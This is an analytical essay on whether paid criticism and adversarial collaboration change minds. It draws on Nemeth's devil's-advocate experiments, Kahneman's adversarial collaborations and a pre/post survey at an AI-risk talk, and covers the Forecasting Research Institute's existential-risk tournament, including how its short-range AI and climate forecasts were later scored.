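Devil's advocates may have been less effective than sincere dissenters because nobody knew what they really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this explanation with groups that discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same script every time. The accomplice was presented as either a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one whose real view was hidden, one known to disagree with the script, and one known to agree with it. Participants then proposed solutions. Sincere dissent produced more and better solutions than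 any of the three alternatives, which did not differ from each other. Even an advocate known to agree with the script had no measurable effect once the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot argue with someone who is pretending.

This qualifies Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for hiring advocates. Paying someone to find a fact doesn't make it less true, but Nemeth measured how listeners respond to an argument. A funder could pay for a good search for evidence and then concentrate on defending itself against the findings. The contest's organisers came closest to Nemeth's devil's advocate when they suggested "red teaming", in which a writer makes the strongest reasonable case against something, whatever the writer thinks.

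But most people who enter a criticism prize choose their own target, and many mean what they write, so they may be more like sincere dissenters. Nemeth's experiments also used short discussions and counted thoughts and solutions. They did not test whether participants reached more accurate beliefs, which are what a cause funder needs.

Nemeth also tells a story about the Catholic Church, which abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited one of her fiercest critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens improved the Church's scrutiny of the evidence, but the outcome fits equally well with the more cynical view that the Church gained credibility for a decision it was going to make anyway.

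### Predictions that could fail

To avoid that problem, people who think paid criticism mainly buys legitimacy need to say what they expect to see. Their view implies at least four predictions that could turn out to be false.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Innocent explanation if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Funders report no change in credence | Staff give their credences before and after reading the criticism, and the two differ | The criticism was weak, or the funder was already right |
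| Money does not move | The funder cuts or closes a programme and credits the criticism | The new credence justifies the same grants |
| Winners share the funder's framework | Prizes go to people who reject the funder's main premises | People who share the framework know the work better |
| Unwelcome results go unpublicised | The funder promotes a finding that makes its cause look less urgent | The finding was too minor or too technical to promote |

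Because of the innocent explanations, a prediction that comes true supports the legitimacy account less than a failed one counts against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a contest leaves grants unchanged 95% of the time if the funder wants legitimacy, and 75% of the time if it wants correction, since much criticism is mistaken or minor. Someone who starts out thinking the two accounts equally likely should move to only 56% for legitimacy if the grants stay the same (0.95 / 1.70), but should drop to 17% if they change (0.05 / 0.30). It would take five independent contests with no effect on grants to reach about 77%.

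A funder could also make some of these predictions fail on purpose more easily than others. Reporting a small change in credence is easy, and a funder that cared only about its image might do so after every contest. Closing a programme is much harder, and publicity falls somewhere in between. Open Philanthropy went against the fourth prediction when it publicly rewarded FRI's tournament report, though it did not have to change any other grant to do so.

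Believers in the legitimacy account should also say in advance how large a change by a funder would persuade them that they are wrong. If they dismiss every change as a trivial concession, they are no longer predicting anything.

### Pointed prizes and slow changes of mind

Defenders of the effective altruism contest can reply that some of its prizes went to pointed attacks on the work of major funders. By Alexander's reasoning, this was the uncomfortable kind of criticism, because it concerned specific work by people who could be embarrassed. He also argues that such attacks can lead to deeper change. Scientists gave up Newton's theory of gravity because they had found specific errors, such as a small discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury, not because it seemed inelegant. He thinks a hundred complaints like Sempere's might reveal a general fault that no sweeping essay could.

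This reply doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, since a person can attack a funder's calculations while agreeing that it should decide by calculation. Praise is also weaker evidence than it looks. The judge who read 170 entries singled out Sempere's review for its prose and admired its explanations of why Open Philanthropy had persisted with the programme, but thought those explanations were probably untrue.

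The same judge offered another defence, arguing that fundamental criticism changes minds slowly. Readers pay slightly more attention the next time the problem comes up, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten the essay that started it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, once believed that critics should concentrate on the movement's conduct because its core ideas were solid, but he later changed his mind. The judge's favourite example is 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that argued with some Marxists in 2012 and ended up surprisingly close to their views.

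This may be how people change their minds, but it is very hard to verify. If readers forget the criticism, nobody can tell whether it changed their minds or they would have changed them anyway. The three-year estimate at least gives a date to check. The contest took place in 2022, so any funder it slowly persuaded should have been thinking differently by 2025.

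## The case that the benefit goes to onlookers, not to the opponents

If criticism takes years to work, the people it persuades may not be the critic's opponents. Daniel Kahneman, who took part in several adversarial collaborations, thought this was normal in science. He expected the scientists watching to learn more from the results than the adversaries did.

Kahneman formed this view during a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, which he describes in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. They were studying a visual effect together and had different theories about the role of attention in it. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He would get that result, and within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her theory. Eventually she designed a test of his theory and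 got the result she expected, and he explained it away too. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit" because people seem to become so much cleverer when they have an unwelcome result to explain.

He did not think anyone was being dishonest. People normally reason forwards, from a theory to its consequences. Before a well-designed test, it is hard for a theorist to think of the extra assumption that would make the theory fit a bad result. The theorist doesn't expect a bad result anyway, so it is easier to accept the test. Once the bad result arrives, the theorist can work backwards from it to the assumption the theory needs, and conclude that the only mistake was agreeing that the experiment would prove anything.

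This weakens the case for having opponents agree on a test first, since they may break the agreement in good faith. But onlookers can still hold them to it.

Kahneman's main example of onlookers changing their minds when the participants did not was behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues change what people do. In one famous study, people prompted to think about old age walked more slowly. Kahneman gave the subject an important chapter in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, then publicly retracted the chapter after the findings were largely discredited. Yet he could not name one important opinion that he had changed as a result. The priming researchers never conceded either. But graduate students learned not to build their careers on priming, and research on it more or less stopped. Kahneman borrowed the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between theories that improve in response to surprises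 and theories that only accumulate excuses. He thought that everyone except perhaps the theorist could eventually tell which kind a theory was.

Onlookers also tend to start with less conviction, so they would move further than the adversaries even if nobody were biased. Suppose a theorist is 95% sure of a theory, an onlooker is at 50%, and a joint experiment produces a result that is three times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. By Bayes's rule, the onlooker should fall to 25%, but the theorist only to 86%. If the theorist thinks of an assumption that makes the result equally likely whether or not the theory is true, they go back to 95%, while an onlooker who distrusts assumptions invented after the result stays near 25%.

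### The Linda experiments

Kahneman's hardest collaboration was with Ralph Hertwig, a student of one of his most persistent critics. By Kahneman's account, both men badly wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other, so they chose Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments on a well-known error of reasoning.

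The experiments used a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. In earlier studies, most people had thought Linda more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky believed that people judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

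Researchers can also ask the question as a frequency: how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description? Each description goes to a different group of participants. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone who is either one, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only friends or only colleagues. On that reading, a higher number is correct. He proposed a less ambiguous wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain.

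Mellers collected the data, and each adversary could propose one more experiment after seeing the first results. The experiments differed in how many other categories, such as high school teachers, participants had to consider alongside the target category. The average estimates, out of 100 people, were as follows.

| Experiment | Other categories | Bank tellers | Wording with "and" | Wording with "and are" |
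|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second (proposed by Hertwig) | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third (proposed by Kahneman) | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Nobody had expected the number of other categories to matter so much. In their separate conclusions, Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had played less of a role in the first and third experiments, but still thought it explained the second. He added that a researcher could make the error appear or vanish by choosing the other categories. Kahneman said the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the ambiguity explanation. He admitted that the second had surprised him completely, and suggested that people think more carefully when they have only one item to judge. He acknowledged that this explanation came after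 the fact, but it led to a new prediction that the error should return if the experimenter gave people something else to think about at the same time.

Each side conceded something, but they still disagreed. They advise future adversaries to expect the first study to be inconclusive, to let each side propose another after seeing results it dislikes, and to have the arbiter record in advance how each side would interpret such results.

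In 2021, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues used the agreed design to test the question again in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. The error appeared again with Linda but not with James, the second character in the original study, and the results did not support Hertwig's idea about ambiguity. That gives a reader with no stake in the argument a reason to lean towards Kahneman on ambiguity, whether or not it persuades Hertwig.

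### What a longer collaboration changed

Three experiments may be too few to change anyone's theory. *How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes a collaboration over several years between three laboratories with different theories of working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind while using it. One central question was whether remembering things and working things out draw on the same limited supply of attention. If they do, doing both at once should make people noticeably worse at them. If each has its own resources, there should be little interference. The laboratories typically had people remember letters while doing arithmetic. They registered their opposing predictions in advance and ran each study in two places. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reports four of the experiments.

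Cowan and colleagues conclude that a project like this will not usually make senior researchers give up their theories. A theory contains many connected hypotheses, so its supporters can revise one after a failed prediction and keep the rest. But all the theories now have to account for the same growing body of evidence, which forces their supporters towards more similar versions. This is a kind of convergence, and more than Kahneman expected. However, this account comes from the participants themselves, and two theories can grow more alike without their supporters becoming any less sure of them.

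Researchers can also see convergence as their rivals coming round to their own view. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, written from the standpoint of one of the competing theories, praises the collaboration for making researchers study each other's models in depth. It also finds that most rival accounts share the core features of its own model and differ mainly in detail and emphasis. In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, Logie (2023), a participant in these debates, suggests that people use different strategies for the same task, so average results can mislead. He also suggests that some rival theories are meant to explain different things, which would mean that part of the dispute was never about facts.

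Onlookers should also be careful with conclusions that adversaries sign together. Cowan and colleagues recall that in the 1990s a journal editor offered to publish a new study if Cowan and a critic, Michel Treisman, ran it jointly. They did the experiments but could not agree on what the results meant. There was too little space for two separate discussions, so they compromised on the text, which the prospect of a prestigious publication made easier. A funder that pays for a joint report creates the same temptation to compromise. Separate closing statements, like Hertwig's and Kahneman's, show readers more accurately where the two sides disagree.

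Many of the participants Isch and colleagues surveyed had become more skeptical of behavioural science in general, apparently because they had seen how easily an experiment's design can favour a conclusion. Yet Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

### Two theories of consciousness

When Kahneman gave his lecture, a Templeton foundation was spending $20 million on five large collaborations about consciousness, and the theorists had to promise to take unfavourable results seriously. Kahneman predicted in the lecture that they would break this promise.

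*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results of one such test. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and arises mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front, plays a central part. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

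The teams showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. The prefrontal cortex also carried some information about what kind of thing a person was seeing, but generally none about which way it was facing. Integrated information theory did better on one prediction, that activity at the back of the brain would last about as long as the image. But the teams did not find the sustained synchronisation it predicted between areas there.

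The results challenged both theories without forcing either side to abandon its own. As Ferrante and colleagues point out, the experiment tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises, so theorists could revise those claims and keep the mathematical or computational core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of workspace theory published their own reading of the data. It adds that these supporters cannot blame the missing burst on weak measurements, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared and other areas responded when it vanished.

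Publishing a different interpretation doesn't necessarily mean breaking a promise, because the interpretation may be correct. A better test of Kahneman's prediction would be whether the revised theory then correctly predicts something new. Lucia Melloni, a senior author of the study, asked in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists*, "who is supposed to change their minds?" Ferrante and colleagues hoped to help the wider scientific community judge the theories. Some of that community has its own theories at stake, because other theories also place consciousness in the prefrontal or visual cortex and share some of the failed predictions.

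Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is much more critical of the method, arguing that the few existing collaborations do not overcome human bias and often end without a decisive discussion. This is a problem for Kahneman's view too, because onlookers learn little from a result that fits both theories equally well. The consciousness study at least ruled out some specific claims, but it did not show onlookers which theory to believe or which laboratory to fund.

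### When opponents did move

Kahneman himself took part in one of the clearest exceptions to his rule. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 survey responses to argue that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked 33,391 working adults how they felt at random moments of the day, found that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers again mediating.

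They began by accepting both findings as valid and looking for a way that both could be true. They hypothesized that only unhappy people stop benefiting from more money. They took the threshold from the earlier study, adjusted it for inflation and looked for a change in the trend at $100,000. Among the least happy 15% or so, happiness rose with income up to that point and then levelled off. In the middle of the distribution it kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

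Killingsworth and colleagues also explained where each original study had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions that most well-off people answered positively, so their scale could detect unhappiness but not separate the fairly happy from the very happy. They should have claimed only that *unhappiness* stops falling. Killingsworth had looked at averages, in which the flat trend among the least happy people and the steep one among the happiest cancelled out.

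Both sides accepted a correction in print, though Deaton took no part and the three researchers warned readers not to assume that he agrees. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The data already existed, both sides considered Killingsworth's measure the better one, and each turned out to be partly right. Even with these advantages, the researchers said they had been lucky to get such a close match between the two studies.

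A more recent case is *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026. People overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture, and two camps disagreed about whether they do so more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Large language models extracted each camp's claims, helped identify the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined these into two preregistered studies that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People did overestimate more when the group was also a local minority. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer together in their measured confidence in the key hypotheses.

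This convergence is direct evidence that adversaries sometimes change their views. The study did not compare the project with one run without AI, so it does not show that AI caused the convergence. It is also unclear how long the convergence will last. But Treisman needed only minutes to explain away a result, so any convergence after the data came in is more than Kahneman would have expected.

Opponents can also settle a specific question without changing their general outlook. Kahneman, who distrusted the intuition of experts, spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, who admired it. They agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, but neither changed his general view of it.

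### Whether onlookers move, and in which direction

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence about onlookers, though the event was not an adversarial collaboration. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience also asked questions.

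About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after, estimating the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) kept the same answer, while 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs.

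Prior familiarity made a large difference. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their average increase was 12 percentage points, compared with only 3 for those who had heard a great deal about it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Before the event, people's estimates had not depended significantly on how much they knew, but afterwards the less familiar gave higher estimates.

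The simplest explanation is that the experts had heard the arguments before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. A sample of ten people is too small to show which explanation is right, and a downward trend based on two of those people could easily be chance.

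The study is better evidence that onlookers can change their views than that they benefit from doing so. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study. The people who came to hear him already gave a median risk ten times that of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey, though the questions differed slightly. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, but they moved towards the only person on stage who was arguing for his own position, and a skeptic with 13 minutes and a good book might have moved them the other way.

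That is a reason to put two committed opponents in front of an audience, as the model of competing advocates in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* would suggest. But it also means a funder should not judge a debate by how far it changed the audience's views. The funder could learn more by checking whether readers of both sides could explain what each side believed and what evidence would change its mind.

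### Why forecasts about 2100 are harder to settle

The disputes over income and minority faces were both about things that people could measure now. The opponents accepted the same data, or the same plan for collecting it, and nobody had to wait decades for the answer. It also took few assumptions to get from the result to the disputed claim. This was less true in the consciousness study, because the theorists could revise their claims about which brain areas were involved without giving up the theory.

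Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 meet none of these conditions well. There are no past cases to reanalyse, and the only decisive result would come too late to be useful. Opponents have to argue over earlier signs, which they interpret in light of their other beliefs. For example, Kestin and Soares mention that AI systems became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. Someone worried about AI can easily treat this as evidence that dangerous systems are closer, while a skeptic can just as easily accept that progress was faster than predicted and still think people will keep control of the systems.

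Agreeing on what the evidence means may not bring opponents closer together. If a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and a worried person puts it at 25%, they might see five independent findings over some years and agree that each is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. The skeptic's estimate should then rise to about 24%, and the worried person's to about 91%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 24 percentage points to 67. They would need far stronger evidence, such as the result of a decisive experiment, to end up close together.

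Unsurprisingly, then, opponents in the AI risk studies of 2022 and 2023 did not converge much on the main question. Onlookers will also find it harder to benefit. Kahneman thought they could eventually see whether a theory was improving or only accumulating excuses, but they need a steady supply of results to do so. Supporters of a forecast about 2100 can defend it through decades of disappointment by saying that the danger has been delayed or was always going to arrive suddenly.

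The closest substitute for a decisive test is a set of cruxes that will have answers within a few years. If the adversaries write down beforehand how much each answer would change their views, onlookers can check later whether it did.

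## Who changed their mind in the 2022 tournament, and who was accurate

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included questions that nobody can settle for decades, such as whether AI will have wiped out humanity by 2100, and smaller ones that would be settled within two to eight years. FRI could see immediately whether opponents had persuaded each other, and a few years later who had been more accurate on the smaller questions.

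### Four rounds of forecasting

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who co-wrote an account of the results with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, describes the procedure in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

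Everyone began by forecasting alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Next it merged the teams so that each contained both groups, and asked for another revision. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts in every round, and together they wrote more than five million words.

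FRI spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years and asked about extinction separately.

Although the teams were mixed and Tetlock helped to run the tournament, it was not an adversarial collaboration as he and Clark use the term. Opponents did not have to agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds, and nobody steered them towards the source of their disagreement. They exchanged written comments online, and FRI did not require them to talk for any set time.

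### Paying now for a forecast about 2100

FRI set money aside to reward accurate forecasts on questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. In one common rule, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance can expect a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

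A small bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so for the long-run questions FRI rewarded people for predicting other people's forecasts. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in that field would say. Suppose an AI expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, and predicts that superforecasters will say 1% and other AI experts 5%. The expert's payment depends on how close the 1% and 5% are to those groups' actual forecasts, not on the 20%, so FRI can pay as soon as the tournament ends.

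This encourages careful thought about 2100 only if the people in the target group think carefully themselves, because a participant who expects them to reason well can predict their answers by reasoning well too. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

The method rewards people for knowing the consensus, which is awkward for a funder worried about bias. Someone who spots an error that everybody else makes will earn the most by predicting that error. FRI avoided penalising dissent by not basing payment on people's own forecasts, but this left nobody with a financial reason to get their own forecast about 2100 right. FRI's main figures come from those forecasts.

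The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), which introduced the report that Open Philanthropy later rewarded, notes that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. The most perceptive forecasters may have been the least worried, but the pattern could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low figures. Without any insight into AI, someone at 0.5% who assumed that the superforecasters agreed would have come close to their median of 0.38%, while someone at 25% who made the same assumption would have missed badly.

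FRI also had teammates vote on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and gave the winners cash prizes. Participants could therefore earn money by persuading others about 2100, but not by being persuaded themselves.

### How far the two groups moved

These were the groups' median estimates for 2100 at the end of the tournament. "Experts" means the AI experts in the estimates for AI, and experts from every field in the estimates for all causes.

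| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks, but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the two groups agreed where they had that kind of record. They disagreed about nuclear war as well as AI. Nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, and superforecasters gave it 0.07%.

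Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts had initially put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 6%, and superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap therefore shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but by only about a third as a ratio, from 12 times to about 8 times. The ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake, because their estimate of the expected loss would still differ about eightfold depending on whom they believed.

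The superforecasters' median fell, moving away from the experts', and the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell further. Karger doubted that persuasion was the cause. The change was statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes independent forecasts, and the forecasters had been talking to each other for months. News about AI safety might also have reassured the experts. According to a commenter on FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' median may also have changed because different people were answering.

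Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. Karger recalled some productive exchanges, in which participants pointed out a fact that someone had overlooked and that person agreed to revise a forecast. In less productive ones, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of existential risk, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would stall.

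Small changes in these numbers are also hard to interpret. FRI asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was 2%, between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. FRI then showed them a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it, so perhaps they only meant "very unlikely".

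An FRI employee who replied to comments on the announcement expected tournament participants to be less suggestible, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. But Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet tried the list on either group. If the list has even a small fraction of the same effect on these forecasters, that effect would be much larger than the superforecasters' change from 0.5% to 0.38%.

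### Why months of argument changed so little

Karger and colleagues think the result would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners. A Bayesian who respects someone's judgement treats that person's forecast as evidence, even without accepting their arguments. When an expert at 6% learns that about a hundred careful forecasters are near 0.5%, each side should consider whether the other knows something it doesn't.

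Karger and colleagues find the result less puzzling if people with limited time and patience were looking for evidence that they were already right. Forecasters have a reason to restrain this habit when they expect to see their scores soon, because a bad forecast will embarrass them, but they have no such reason when forecasting for 2100. In support of this explanation, Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and that they overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

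The contrast between long and short range is weak evidence. Strong proponents of AI risk give high long-range forecasts more or less by definition, and a person can sincerely believe that AI will be safe in 2024 and dangerous in 2060. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because FRI could check them against what the other participants said, and the proponents had a financial reason to get them right. They suggest that people who worried a great deal about AI did not realise how unusual their views were, though those people could still be right about AI.

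The explanation applies to both sides, since a superforecaster who thinks the risk is negligible is equally safe from embarrassment. Both sides also had reasons a Bayesian could accept for discounting each other's forecasts. The superforecasters knew that people who study extinction for a living may have chosen the subject because it frightened them. The experts knew that the superforecasters had earned their reputation by forecasting elections and the price of gold, usually a year or two ahead.

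Many participants had a simpler explanation, that the discussion was poor. One who commented on the announcement spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. The team had a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and their notes were often hasty. Another participant had never known people to change their minds much in comment threads, and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether first teaming people with others from their own group had made both sides more stubborn.

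Participants also complained that others knew too little about AI. One said that most of the worried participants had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and had not addressed the best criticism of their view. Another said much the same about the skeptics. A biologist who took part as an expert had little to add on AI and went along with everyone else's predictions. FRI had classified the experts by their publications and work history, which would not guarantee that they kept up with the latest language models.

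The recruitment of experts also matters when using the XPT to check cause-funder bias. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had some connection to the movement whose funders the exercise might be expected to correct. A commenter also suggested that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI might cause it.

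Karger thought selection could also have made the disagreement between experts and superforecasters look smaller than it was. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to enter a tournament. Three superforecasters told him they did not want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

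Poor engagement explains less than these complaints suggest. FRI found that few minds changed "even among the most active participants", who presumably had not lost interest. Its 2023 follow-up gave people much more time to argue about AI alone, and they did not converge much either. Such disagreement also occurs outside organised debates. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

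A better explanation may be that participants disagreed least about the questions they could argue about most concretely. Both groups expected AI to advance quickly. The median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

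AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written arguments, the less worried participants expected regulation or collective restraint to stop people from using dangerous systems, and were more confident that researchers would learn to make AI act on human values. Learning more about what AI can do would not settle either question.

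### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test of AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
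|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How much this should raise trust in the experts' view of AI progress depends on how independent the four results are. If they were fully independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as one result, the ratio is only about 2.5 (24.6 divided by 9.7). The right ratio is somewhere between the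 two, probably nearer 2.5.

On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

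Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. A funder that wants to check its expectations for the next few years could start by extending the current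 trend.

FRI then tested whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of each long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts were both more worried about AI and better at forecasting it, but FRI measured accuracy over all the questions, including those on climate technology, where the experts' optimism made them less accurate.

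In the 2024 interview, Karger had predicted a muddled result. FRI had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. Two people who make the same forecast for 2024 will get the same score, however much they disagree about 2100. Karger compared the problem to looking at the start of a curve, where steady and explosive growth are hard to tell apart.

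The scoring also removes one argument for preferring the superforecasters. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it may bring engineered pandemics sooner. Clancy, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy but not writing on its behalf, treats the XPT forecasts as the best available default.

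Clancy calculated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters', so whether faster science looked good depended heavily on which group one believed. It looked good under the superforecasters' forecasts unless one placed an enormous value on humanity's distant future, but it could look bad under the experts' forecasts even if that future was worth only a little more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters. There may be good reasons for that choice, but the superforecasters' accuracy in the XPT does not support it.

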